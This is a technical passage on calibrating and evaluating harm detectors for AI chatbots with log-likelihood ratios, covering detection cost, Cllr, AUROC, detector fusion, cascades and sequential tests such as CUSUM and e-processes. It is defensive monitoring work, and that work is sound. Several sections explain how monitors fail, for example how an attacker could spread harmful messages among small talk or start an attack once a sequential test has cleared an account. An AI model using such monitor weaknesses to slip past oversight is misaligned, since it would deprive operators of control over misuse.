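NIST calls the average cost per case the detection cost function. For a rare event, the tester divides it by the cost of never flagging, which leaves the normalised cost

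FNR(η) + e^η × FPR(η)

A perfect detector has a cost of 0. Never flagging anything has a cost of 1, so an operator whose detector has a cost above 1 would do better without it.

Calibrated LLRs cannot do that badly, apart from chance variation in the test set. By the universal bound, e^η × FPR is at most the detection rate, which is 1 minus the miss rate, so e^η × FPR plus the miss rate is at most 1.

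In the running example, the cost at η = 2.30 is 0.232 + 10 × 0.0117 = 0.35. At η = 6.91, it is 0.789 + 1,000 × 0.000072 = 0.86.

These figures are actual costs, because the threshold came from the base rate and the error costs alone. The minimum cost is the lowest that any threshold could have given on the same test cases, found by using their labels. It depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so if it is too high, the developer needs a better detector. The actual cost minus the minimum is the calibration loss, the part of the cost that a better conversion could remove.

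The actual cost can be far higher than the minimum cost. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition among detectors of synthetic speech, in which genuine recordings were the targets and the organisers ranked entries by minimum cost. Among teams that could use outside training data, the winner had a minimum cost of 0.075 but an actual cost of 1.0, the same as accepting every recording. Its scores were between 0 and 1, so it did accept every recording at the Bayes threshold of −0.64. Fourteen of the 34 entries in this category had an actual cost of exactly 1. The third-placed entry had a minimum cost of 0.094 and the lowest actual cost of all, 0.138.

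The organisers encouraged teams to submit LLRs but did not require it, and calibration could not improve a team's rank. Some later work gives more weight to the actual cost. *QBFF* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, calculates it at the competition's Bayes threshold without tuning the threshold for each system.

### What overconfident LLRs cost

Suppose the detector in the running example reports twice the true LLR. At η = 6.91, it flags every conversation with a true LLR above 3.45. The detection rate rises from 21% to 64% and the false-alarm rate from 0.007% to 0.40%, so the normalised cost is 0.364 + 1,000 × 0.0040 = 4.4. In ten million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, the operator catches about 42 more harmful ones and gets about 39,000 more false alarms. That is a bad trade, because this threshold corresponds to valuing one catch at 100 false alarms. Doubling the LLRs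 does not change the ranking, so the AUROC is still 0.983 and the minimum cost is still 0.86. The calibration loss is therefore 4.4 − 0.86 = 3.5.

The table gives the normalised cost for this error and two others. In the last column, every LLR is 2.3 too high, which happens if the developer counts each harmful training case ten times and forgets to correct for it.

| η | Correct LLRs | Doubled | Halved | All 2.3 too high |
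|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 2.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 4.61 | 0.63 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| 6.91 | 0.86 | 4.4 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 11.5 | 0.995 | 32 | 1.00 | 1.2 |

Halving the LLRs makes the operator flag too little, but the resulting cost can't exceed that of never flagging. The cost of doubling them has no such limit, because the weight on the false-alarm rate grows with e^η. At a threshold of 2.30, however, halving raises the cost more than doubling does. A cautious calibration method that shrinks all LLRs towards zero is therefore safe at very high thresholds but can raise the cost substantially at moderate ones.

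A test at a single threshold can miss such errors. If the developer subtracts 6.91 from all the doubled LLRs, the cost at η = 6.91 falls back to 0.86, and the detector looks perfectly calibrated at that threshold. But the cost at η = 2.30 rises from 0.43 to 0.53, and an operator would find the problem only after changing the cost ratio.

### Normalised Bayes error plots

Brümmer and de Villiers therefore plot the cost over a range of thresholds. The horizontal axis of their normalised Bayes error plot shows the log effective odds, which are −η, so the rarest events and highest thresholds are on the left. The vertical axis shows the cost divided by the cost of the better policy that ignores the detector, which is to never flag when η is positive and always flag when it is negative.

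The plot has one curve for the actual cost, one for the minimum and a horizontal line at 1. The vertical distance between the curves is the calibration loss at each threshold. Where the actual curve rises above the line, using the LLRs gives a higher cost than ignoring them. Where even the minimum curve approaches the line, the detector is of little use at that threshold, however well calibrated it is. Markers based on the Rule of 30 show where the test set has too few errors for the curves to be reliable.

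Brümmer and de Villiers drew such a plot for simulated scores with deliberately wrong LLRs, some shifted and some multiplied by a constant. Only the halved LLRs stayed below the line everywhere.

An operator needs only the part of the plot that covers the thresholds they might use. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and people disagree about whether a miss is as bad as 100 or 10,000 false alarms, those thresholds run from 2.3 to 6.9. If the two curves are close together throughout that range, everyone in the dispute can use the same LLRs.

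### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) condenses all thresholds into one number. For T targets and N non-targets, it is

Cllr = ½ × [ (1/T) × Σ log₂(1 + e^−LLR) over the targets + (1/N) × Σ log₂(1 + e^LLR) over the non-targets ]

Each term is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that Bayes' rule gives to the correct answer when the prior odds are even. An LLR of 0 gives that answer a probability of ½, so its term is 1 bit, and a detector that always outputs 0 has a Cllr of 1. Perfect LLRs would have a Cllr of 0. In the running example, Cllr is 0.24, so the score removes an average of 0.76 bits from the 1 bit of uncertainty in even prior odds.

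The minimum Cllr is the Cllr after the pool adjacent violators (PAV) algorithm has recalibrated the scores on the test data. Subtracting it from the original Cllr gives the calibration loss in bits. Because PAV uses the test labels, it fits some of the noise, which makes the estimated loss somewhat too large on a small test set.

A Cllr above 1 means that the LLRs are worse than having none. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes such values as a sign of both poor calibration and weak discrimination, but they imply only poor calibration. One entry in Wang and colleagues' competition had a Cllr of 2.32, although it could separate genuine from fake speech with an error rate of 6% for each.

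Cllr penalises confident mistakes heavily. A harmless conversation with an LLR of 10 contributes log₂(1 + e^10) = 14.4 bits before averaging, compared with 0.016 bits for one with an LLR of −4.5. A single infinite LLR with the wrong sign makes Cllr infinite.

Even so, Cllr's penalty can be too small for rare events. Among 10,000 harmless conversations, one with an LLR of 10 raises Cllr by only 0.0007. It raises the normalised cost at η = 6.91 by 0.1, because the cost at that threshold multiplies the false-alarm rate, here 1 in 10,000, by 1,000. Ten such conversations would add 0.007 to Cllr and 1.0 to the cost, enough to make the running example's detector worse than flagging nothing at that threshold.

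Written as an integral over thresholds, Cllr is

[1/(2 log 2)] × ∫ [FNR(t) + e^t × FPR(t)] / (1 + e^t) dt

The first bracket inside the integral is the normalised cost. Dividing it by 1 + e^t weights it by 1/2 at a threshold of 0, 1/11 at 2.30 and 1/1,001 at 6.91. For a detector that always reports 0, thresholds between −2.3 and 2.3 account for 86% of Cllr, and thresholds above 6.91 account for 0.07%. This weighting suits a developer who knows nothing about future uses, but not one who knows that the event is rare and that misses are not costly enough to offset its rarity.

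For the detectors in the table, doubling the LLRs and halving them both raise Cllr from 0.24 to 0.31. By Cllr, the two mistakes are equally bad and fairly minor, but at η = 6.91 doubling gives a cost of 4.4 and halving a cost of 1.0. Adding 2.3 to every LLR gives the worst Cllr, 0.43, but a far lower cost than doubling at that threshold.

A developer can avoid this by averaging costs only over thresholds that might be used. Flores and colleagues derive a version of cross-entropy that covers a bounded range of base rates and costs. NIST's 2012 two-threshold criterion had the same purpose. Brümmer and Doddington describe it as sensitive to calibration only where false alarms are rare.

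### AUROC and the equal error rate

The AUROC does not measure calibration. Flores and colleagues point out that it describes an ideally recalibrated version of the detector, which may perform much better than the one in use. It also averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, so those below 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUROC.

Suppose 0.1% of the harmless conversations in the running example are unusual and score higher than any harmful conversation. The AUROC drops from 0.983 to 0.982. At η = 2.30, the minimum cost rises by only 0.01. At η = 6.91, flagging the unusual conversations would alone cost 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the best policy is to flag nothing, and the detector is worthless at this η.

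Speech researchers often instead use the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. This threshold is also chosen after the results are known. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a detector of fake speech that had an equal error rate of 0.21% on recordings like those it was trained on. With the threshold from that set, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in recordings collected from the internet. Its equal error rate on the internet recordings was 11.2%, which would suggest a weaker but usable detector.

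Rescaling the scores with a correction that needed no labels reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%, yet the equal error rate stayed exactly the same. Zhou and Wang prove that it had to. After any strictly increasing conversion, each threshold on the new scores flags the same cases as some threshold on the old ones, so the ROC curve cannot change. (On a second collection, in which 96% of the recordings were fake, the same correction made the decisions worse.)

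### Accuracy, F1 and precision-recall curves

Accuracy depends on the threshold, but with rare events it mostly measures how rarely the detector flags anything. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. The detector in the running example, at η = 2.30, catches 77% of the harmful conversations but is less accurate, at 98.8%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. It has a built-in cost ratio that depends on the base rate and the detector, although it may seem suited to rare events because it ignores the harmless cases that the detector correctly leaves alone. A case scoring exactly at the threshold with the highest F1 has a probability of being a target equal to half of that F1.

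On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the running example reaches an F1 of 0.93 at a threshold that corresponds to weighting a miss as about 1.1 false alarms. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the highest F1 is 0.10, and its threshold corresponds to weighting a miss as 19 false alarms. At this rate, an operator who considers a miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms but picks the threshold by F1 would catch 9% of harmful conversations, at a normalised cost of 0.91. A threshold based on the operator's own weighting would catch 77%, at a normalised cost of 0.35.

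*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises against F1, its variants, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between flags and true labels. It recommends the expected cost instead, with the decision threshold fixed during development and costs chosen for the task. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* adds that the expected cost is easier to interpret and to adapt to a new application.

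Many developers replace the AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate. A detector that guesses at random has an area equal to the base rate, so results from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. The detector in the running example has an area of 0.98 when half of all cases are harmful and about 0.04 when one in 100,000 is. In the second case, half the area comes from the 4% of harmful conversations with the highest scores, all of which have LLRs above 9. A developer who maximises this area optimises for thresholds far above 2.30 or even 6.91.

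McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common belief that the AUPRC is generally better than the AUROC when targets are rare. They also show that the AUPRC can favour improvements for groups in which the target is more common. In a monitor, this could improve detection of the most common kind of misuse while worsening detection of rarer kinds.

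### Calibration metrics as diagnostics

Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, is nearly always small for rare events. A useless detector that always outputs the base rate has an error of zero. The detector with doubled LLRs also has a very low error. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, this detector's average output is about 0.055% instead of the correct 0.001%, so its expected calibration error is about 0.0005. Almost all conversations are harmless and have predicted probabilities near zero, so the few with badly wrong probabilities add little to the average.

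In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Luciana Ferrer and Daniel Ramos object to judging detectors by calibration metrics, including their own, because a miscalibrated detector can be the best available. They compared two image classifiers on the same test set using normalised cross-entropy, which resembles Cllr but uses the test set's base rates. Lower is better, and a value of 1 again means no better than always stating the base rates. The first classifier scored 0.101 after calibration. The second scored 0.092 without calibration, although miscalibration accounted for a fifth of that figure. The second also had lower costs under all three sets of error costs they tried.

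Reporting a calibration metric alongside accuracy or the AUROC can leave a buyer unable to choose between two detectors, because each may be better on one metric. A proper scoring rule compares them on a single number, but the choice of rule matters. Ferrer and Ramos caution that the Brier score gives little weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, so it is a doubtful choice when the stakes are high. This concern applies to rare-event detection, where nearly all probabilities are near 0.

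They recommend using calibration metrics only during development, to diagnose whether a calibration step would help. They define calibration loss as the cross-entropy, or another proper score, before the calibration step minus the same score after it. The developer fits the step on data other than the test cases, so the loss measures an improvement that the developer could achieve in practice.

Expected calibration error often misrepresents how well a classifier is calibrated. On one speaker-verification test, Ferrer and Ramos measured a normalised cross-entropy of 1.97, about twice the value obtained by always stating the base rate. Calibration reduced it to 0.008, so miscalibration accounted for almost all of the original value, yet the expected calibration error had been only 8.6%. In a simulation with 400 cases, the same metric indicated slight miscalibration in a classifier that was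 perfectly calibrated by construction. The metric compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies in groups of test cases, and those frequencies are noisy when the groups are small.

Calibration still matters under their argument. A large calibration loss also shows up in the proper score or the actual cost, both of which reflect discrimination too. Separating calibration from discrimination is useful only to someone who can still change the system. A company that buys a detector and cannot recalibrate it should look at the actual cost.

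### A metric designed for extreme rarity

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, criticises the usual metrics for a different reason. As an event becomes rarer, the threshold that maximises F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient moves towards the end of the scale, until the forecaster hardly ever raises an alarm. In simulations with base rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the best threshold for F1 on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.55 to 0.99 for a moderately good forecaster. Nikolopoulos proposes to maximise

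TPR / [α × FPR + (1 − α)]

where α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much an institution minds false alarms. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so the best threshold stays where it is when events become rarer.

Whether that is an advantage depends on the costs. With fixed error costs, the Bayes threshold should rise as the base rate falls. Nikolopoulos acknowledges this but argues that in areas such as financial supervision, the cost of a miss grows roughly in proportion to the rarity of the event, so the two changes cancel and η stays constant. This assumption may describe how regulators react to a surprising bank failure. It is hard to defend for a chatbot, where it would mean that one missed plan for an attack does ten times the harm when such plans are ten times rarer.

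The value of α also needs care, because the likelihood ratio at the best threshold is at most α/(1 − α), as setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows. With α at 0.5, the highest value in the simulations, the rule flags some cases whose evidence is neutral or favours the non-target. In the running example, it would flag 7.3% of harmless conversations at every base rate. Stating a cost ratio is easier than choosing α, which the operator would have to set to about 0.94 to get a threshold of 2.30 and about 0.9999 to get 6.91.

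In the simulations, the moderately good forecaster's average AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.999 across the five base rates, although it should not depend on the base rate. This suggests that the simulated score distributions also changed, so rarity alone may not explain all of the change in the thresholds.

### Comparing detectors early in development

The AUROC is still suitable for comparing early versions of a detector. Brümmer and de Villiers recommend measures that ignore calibration at that stage, because the developer can calibrate the scores later. Penalising a promising detector for poorly calibrated scores could even lead to the wrong choice. Ferrer and Ramos tested the language model GPT-2 on a two-class task, with four worked examples in the prompt and with none. The version with examples had the worse normalised cross-entropy before calibration (1.07 against 0.92) but the better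 one afterwards (0.40 against 0.50).

Estimating the AUROC also takes less data than estimating the minimum cost. With 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the AUROC's standard error in the running example is about 0.005. The same sample is almost useless for estimating the minimum cost at η = 6.91, because on average it contains only 0.07 harmless conversations above that threshold. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so the developer can use whatever mix of cases is available.

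Improving a detector's overall ranking usually helps at high thresholds too. Brümmer and de Villiers show that the equal error rate, measured on the convex hull of the ROC curve, equals a perfectly calibrated detector's highest error rate across all effective base rates. Lowering it therefore tends to reduce minimum costs across thresholds. They add that costs can still rise at some thresholds, because a change that improves the middle of the ROC curve can worsen the end where false alarms are rare. Before choosing between detectors with similar AUROCs, a developer should therefore collect enough harmless cases to compare their minimum costs at the intended threshold.

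## Combining detectors and accumulating evidence over time

A company can often get more than one score for the same case, for instance from a probe and a language-model classifier, or from each message a user sends. If the scores are log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) and the evidence behind them is independent, the combined LLR is their sum. Raw scores and probabilities can't be combined this way, which is one of the main reasons to use LLRs.

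### Adding LLRs

If two scores are independent among targets and also among non-targets, the probability of seeing both in each class is the product of their separate probabilities. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore the product of the two likelihood ratios, and the joint LLR is l₁ + l₂.

Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a probe gives a conversation an LLR of 7.5 and a classifier gives it 4.5. The LLRs sum to 12.0, and adding the log prior odds of −11.5 gives posterior log odds of 0.5, or a 62% probability of harm. A developer who converted each LLR to posterior log odds first would get −4.0 and −7.0. Their sum is −11.0, which is too low because it includes the prior log odds twice.

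In the running example, the LLR has a mean of 4.5 for harmful conversations and −4.5 for harmless ones, with a variance of 9. Adding an independent detector of the same quality doubles the means and the variance. At a Bayes threshold of 6.91, the detection rate rises from 21% to 69%, while the false-alarm rate rises only from 0.007% to 0.009%.

Adding two detectors' LLRs requires their scores to be independent only within each class. Over all traffic, two good detectors always agree to some extent, since both give harmful conversations high scores. The sum becomes inaccurate when they also make the same mistakes.

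### Correlated detectors

Suppose that both detectors are like the one in the running example and that their scores have a correlation of ρ within each class. Working out the ratio of the two joint bell curves gives

joint LLR = (l₁ + l₂)/(1 + ρ)

Two readings of 3 therefore combine to 6 if the detectors are independent, 4 if ρ is 0.5, and 3 if ρ is 1, where the second detector only repeats the first. The table shows the effect at a threshold of 6.91. The normalised cost is 0.86 for one detector alone and 1 for never flagging.

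| ρ | Joint LLR of two readings of 3 | Detection rate, correct formula | Cost, correct formula | Cost, plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 69% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 40% | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 21% | 0.86 | 4.4 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second detector is still useful if the operator accounts for the correlation, but simply adding the two log-likelihood ratios gives worse results than using neither detector.

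With n equally good detectors and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the sum has to be divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. However many detectors there are, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, or two if ρ is 0.5. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of dependent sources whose estimates have normally distributed errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

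Adding two detectors' log likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence even when the correlation between their scores is low. Suppose again that 1% of harmless conversations are crime fiction, that both detectors give fiction scores centred on 2, and that their errors are otherwise independent. The correlation across all harmless conversations is then only 0.04. A score of 3 from either detector has a likelihood ratio of 59, so addition gives a conversation with two such scores a ratio of about 3,400, but the true ratio is about 260. The gap arises because a harmless conversation that scores 3 or higher on one detector is probably fiction, and fiction often scores high on the other detector too.

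### Fusion by logistic regression

Developers seldom know ρ, and real detectors differ in quality. The usual remedy is fusion, which extends the straight-line conversion to several scores:

LLR = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ

Logistic regression finds the offset and the weights from labelled cases that have a score from every detector. If the inputs are the LLRs of two equally good detectors, the best weight for each is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the LLRs. The regression finds this weight without a separate estimate of ρ. Brümmer and de Villiers point out that the fused output is also calibrated, because the objective penalises poor calibration.

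A correct weight can be negative. If one detector separates the class averages by 3 standard deviations, another separates them by 1, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the correct weights on the raw scores are 3.3 and −0.67. The second weight is negative because a high score from the weaker detector is mostly a sign of noise that has also raised the better detector's score.

Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, tested fusion on pairs of blog posts that might share an author. They had two posts of about 1,000 characters from each of 2,287 people. Five of their systems counted stylistic features, such as character pairs or comma use, and two compared the texts using language models. The best style system had a log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) of 0.471. Fusing three of the style systems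 lowered it to 0.440, and adding the other two did not help. The better language-model system had a Cllr of 0.388 on its own and 0.362 when fused with the other one. The best mixture of both kinds reached 0.325. They tried all 120 combinations, so a little of the best mixture's advantage may be luck, but the results fit the correlation formula's prediction that adding a different kind of detector helps more than adding another of the same kind.

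Many developers average the detectors' log-odds. For two equally good detectors, the average ranks cases as well as the joint LLR, since one is a multiple of the other, but it is on the right scale only if ρ is 1. If the detectors are independent, the average is half the true LLR, and at a threshold of 6.91 it catches 13% of harmful conversations, fewer than either detector would catch alone. Developers can correct the scale by calibrating the average as a new raw score. This takes only two parameters however many detectors there are, so it is sensible when targets are scarce.

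Neither method removes the crime-fiction problem, because a weighted sum cannot give the second high score less weight when the first is already high. A developer should therefore check how many harmless cases get high fused LLRs, as they would for a single detector.

### Paying for a second detector only when it can change the decision

A cascade scores every case with a detector that uses little compute, such as a probe, and only some cases with one that uses more, such as a language-model classifier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use cascades. The theory of the Bayes threshold also determines which cases should go on to the second stage.

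After the first LLR, l₁, the operator can clear the case, flag it, or pay c for the second detector and then decide. Let costs be in units of one false alarm, and let t = η − l₁ be the evidence still missing. If the detectors are independent, the second one leads to a flag when its LLR is at least t. For a case that the operator would otherwise clear, the second detector is worth its price when

e^(−t) × TPR₂(t) − FPR₂(t) > c

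The first term is the expected saving from harm that the second detector catches, and the second term is the cost of the false alarms it adds. For a case that the operator would otherwise flag, the condition is

[1 − FPR₂(t)] − e^(−t) × FNR₂(t) > c

Here the saving comes from avoiding false alarms, minus the loss from harmful cases that the second detector wrongly clears. Both formulas assume that harm is still unlikely after the first score. Otherwise, c must be divided by the probability that the case is harmless. The second detector is most useful when t is near zero, so the two conditions give a lower and an upper threshold for l₁.

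Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, so η is 2.30. Suppose also that both detectors are like the one in the running example, and that running the second costs a hundredth of a human review. The lower threshold is −1.5 and the upper one is 11.9. At the lower threshold, the chance of harm is about 1 in 460,000, but the second detector costs so little that it is still worth running. Fewer than 1% of harmful conversations score above 11.9, so this cascade clears cases early but hardly ever flags them early. If the second detector cost half a review, the thresholds would narrow to 1.8 and 5.8. The table gives the results for ten million conversations, 100 of them harmful, when running the second detector costs a hundredth of a review.

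| Policy | Runs of the second detector | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 0 | 77 | 117,000 | 349,000 |
| Both on everything | 10 million | 94 | 39,000 | 196,000 |
| Cascade | 1.6 million | 93 | 36,000 | 119,000 |

The cascade loses one harmful conversation and saves 84% of the cost of the second detector.

If the detectors are correlated, the second LLR must measure only the evidence that the second score adds to the first. The developer can estimate this by fusing both scores on a random sample of cases. Calibrating the second detector on ordinary traffic would overstate its evidence, because the harmless conversations that reach it are those the first detector wrongly flagged.

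### Repeated looks

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per look adds up when a monitor checks the same account repeatedly. Over 1,000 independent looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. Dependence between looks can lower this chance, but no form of dependence can raise it above 10%, the sum of the false-alarm probabilities for each look.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives the example of a detector that checks every token of a language model's text to find where the model starts making things up. The texts have about 120 tokens, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per text requires a rate of about 0.01% per token. That calculation treats the checks as independent, but neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94 in one of Itkin's detectors.

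Calibrating on the highest score in each harmless conversation limits total false alarms, but it does not combine weak evidence from several messages, so a conversation in which no single message is suspicious enough will go undetected. To combine that evidence, the monitor has to accumulate log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) across messages.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up LLRs as they arrive and stops at one of two bounds. At the upper bound the tester decides for the target, and at the lower one for the non-target. For a false-alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, the bounds are

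upper = log[(1 − β)/α], lower = log[β/(1 − α)]

With α at 0.01% and β at 10%, the bounds are 9.1 and −2.3. Each sequence of evidence that ends at the upper bound is at least e^upper times as probable for a target as for a non-target, so the same is true of all such sequences together. Their total probability is 1 − β for a target and α for a non-target, so (1 − β)/α is at least e^upper. The lower bound follows in the same way. The formulas are slightly approximate because the sum usually goes a little past a bound. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) gives the more cautious bounds log(1/α) and log β, here 9.2 and −2.3, which keep both error rates within their limits.

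Suppose that messages have an average LLR of 0.1 if they come from a harmful account and −0.1 if they come from a harmless one, with a variance of 0.2 in both cases. A test with a fixed number of messages would need 125 per account to reach these error rates. Wald's test needs about 80 on average for harmful accounts and about 25 for harmless ones. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer on average.

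A monitor can rarely use the lower bound unchanged, because the test would clear the account after about 25 harmless messages and stop checking it, and the user could then start an attack. Removing the lower bound does not solve this, because after 1,000 harmless messages the sum would be about −100, and it would take 1,000 harmful messages to bring it back to zero.

### CUSUM for a change partway through

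The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + LLR_t), with an alarm when S_t reaches h

A long harmless history therefore does not delay the alarm. In the example, with h set to 9.2, the alarm comes just under 90 messages after the account turns harmful.

In exchange, CUSUM offers a weaker guarantee, which is that the average time between false alarms is at least e^h, here 10,000 messages. If the monitor runs long enough, it will raise a false alarm on every harmless account.

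This guarantee also requires true LLRs. Itkin shows that for any other score the average time to a false alarm is roughly e^(ωh), where ω is the positive number that makes the average of e^(ω × score) over non-targets equal to 1. For a true LLR, ω is 1, because the average likelihood ratio of non-targets is 1. If a detector reports twice the true LLR, ω is 0.5, and an h of 9.2 gives a false alarm about every 100 messages instead of every 10,000.

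An operator can correct a wrong scale by moving the threshold h, but cannot recover evidence missing from the score. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the average delay cannot be much shorter than the logarithm of the time between false alarms divided by the average evidence per observation. For Itkin's texts, with one false alarm per 100 tokens, this bound is about 1.3 tokens. The best detector caught only 24% of errors and took an average of 11.5 tokens to catch them. Its score carried 0.78 units of evidence per token, compared with an estimated 3.5 in the underlying features, and isotonic regression raised the score's evidence by only 12%. A simple linear detector took 31 tokens. Most of the best detector's improvement over it came from a better score for each token, and only about a quarter came from accumulating evidence.

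*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to catch users who lead a model step by step into giving harmful answers. For each turn, it subtracts the average log-odds in harmless conversations from the log-odds of the turn's risk score. When CUSUM's running total is high but still below the alarm threshold, a more compute-intensive check simulates how the conversation might continue, so the system is also a cascade. On the main test set, it caught 88.7% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7.9%. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% and did so earlier, but the false-alarm rate rose to 13.8%.

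These increments are not LLRs, because they average zero in harmless conversations, whereas a true LLR has a negative average there and so lowers the total over time. Without that downward drift, the total tends to rise gradually in long harmless conversations. This matters little in Yan and colleagues' data, where conversations last about five turns, but it would matter in an account with thousands of messages.

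CUSUM settings may also fail to carry over from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a CUSUM rule, developed on GPT-4o mini, for detecting drift in long dialogues. Applied unchanged to other models, the rule caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An operator who wants to limit the chance of ever flagging a harmless account can use an e-process. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average over non-targets is at most 1, and the likelihood ratio is the simplest example, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) notes. If each new e-value averages at most 1 given everything that came before, their running product is an e-process. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits how high it can go:

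P(the product ever reaches 1/α | non-target) ≤ α

The product behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair or unfavourable game. Suppose many such gamblers play, each stopping on reaching 1/α. Their average fortune is still at most 1. If a share q of them reach 1/α, they alone contribute at least q/α to that average, so q cannot exceed α.

For a lifetime false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the likelihood ratio has to reach 10,000, an LLR of 9.2. A harmful account in the example reaches that threshold after about 95 messages. The operator can check the ratio after every message for years, and the 0.01% limit still holds.

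A time limit allows a lower threshold. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), an operator who commits to a maximum number of looks can still stop early, but loses the guarantee by continuing past that maximum. If the example monitor covers only the first 50 messages of each account, an LLR threshold of 7.8 is enough.

In a plain product, as in Wald's test, evidence from past good behaviour offsets later evidence of bad behaviour. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) solves this by starting a separate product at every possible time of change and taking a weighted average of them, with weights that add up to 1. The average is still an e-process, so Ville's bound holds. With equal weights on 1,000 possible starting points, each product is divided by 1,000, so the one that starts at the right moment may need up to 6.9 more LLR. In the example, replacing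 CUSUM's guarantee with a lifetime one could therefore delay detection by up to about 70 messages.

### E-valuator

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to AI agents that work through a task step by step. A second model, the verifier, scores each step, and the aim is to detect early that the agent will fail. The test statistic is the likelihood ratio of the sequence of scores so far, comparing runs that fail with runs that succeed.

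For each step number, Sadhuka and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts failure from all scores up to that step, then remove the training base rate to get the likelihood ratio. They do this instead of adding up separate LLRs because the scores of successive steps depend on each other. For steps beyond the longest usable training runs, they reuse the last fitted regression.

One version of the method raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, the threshold given by Ville's inequality. The other records the highest ratio in each successful run of a separate sample and sets the threshold from those maxima by rank. A poor estimate of the ratio then reduces detections but does not cause false alarms to exceed their cap.

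They tested both on six sets of mathematics and general questions. On one of them, HotpotQA, with the false-alarm rate capped at 40%, the rank-based version detected 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 31%. A variant of the Ville threshold detected 84%, but its false-alarm rate was 41%, slightly over the cap. A rank-based threshold on the verifier's raw scores had a false-alarm rate of only 12% but detected 36% of failures. On other data, Schirmer and colleagues found that a single threshold on the raw score did about as well as e-valuator.

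Sadhuka and colleagues also show why a threshold on a calibrated probability does not limit the false-alarm rate to the same value. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are correct. Stopping every run whose chance is 1% or less stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded, so the false-alarm rate is about 50%, not the 1% that the threshold may suggest.

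A few hundred labelled runs were enough for these experiments, where the caps were loose. Meeting a cap of 0.01% with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues name early detection of harmful behaviour as an application for future work.

### Many weak signals from one account

Suppose one account in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, so the Bayes threshold for an account is 6.91. Messages have the same weak LLRs as before, averaging 0.1 for harmful accounts and −0.1 for harmless ones, and no single message comes near the threshold. After 45 independent messages, the total LLR is as informative as one score in the running example, and the operator catches 21% of harmful accounts. The operator catches 76% after 100 messages, with a false-alarm rate of 0.008%, and 98% after 200 messages, with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%.

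These LLRs have to compare harmful accounts with harmless ones. A detector trained on single messages compares harmful messages with harmless ones, and most messages from a harmful account may be innocent. If 1 in 20 is harmful, a message with a likelihood ratio of L contributes

log(0.95 + 0.05 × L)

to the LLR of the account. In the running example, a typical harmful message has an LLR of 4.5 and contributes 1.70, while a typical harmless one has −4.5 and contributes only −0.05. One harmful message and 19 harmless ones then make +0.7. Adding the original LLRs would give −81, and the attacker could hide behind small talk.

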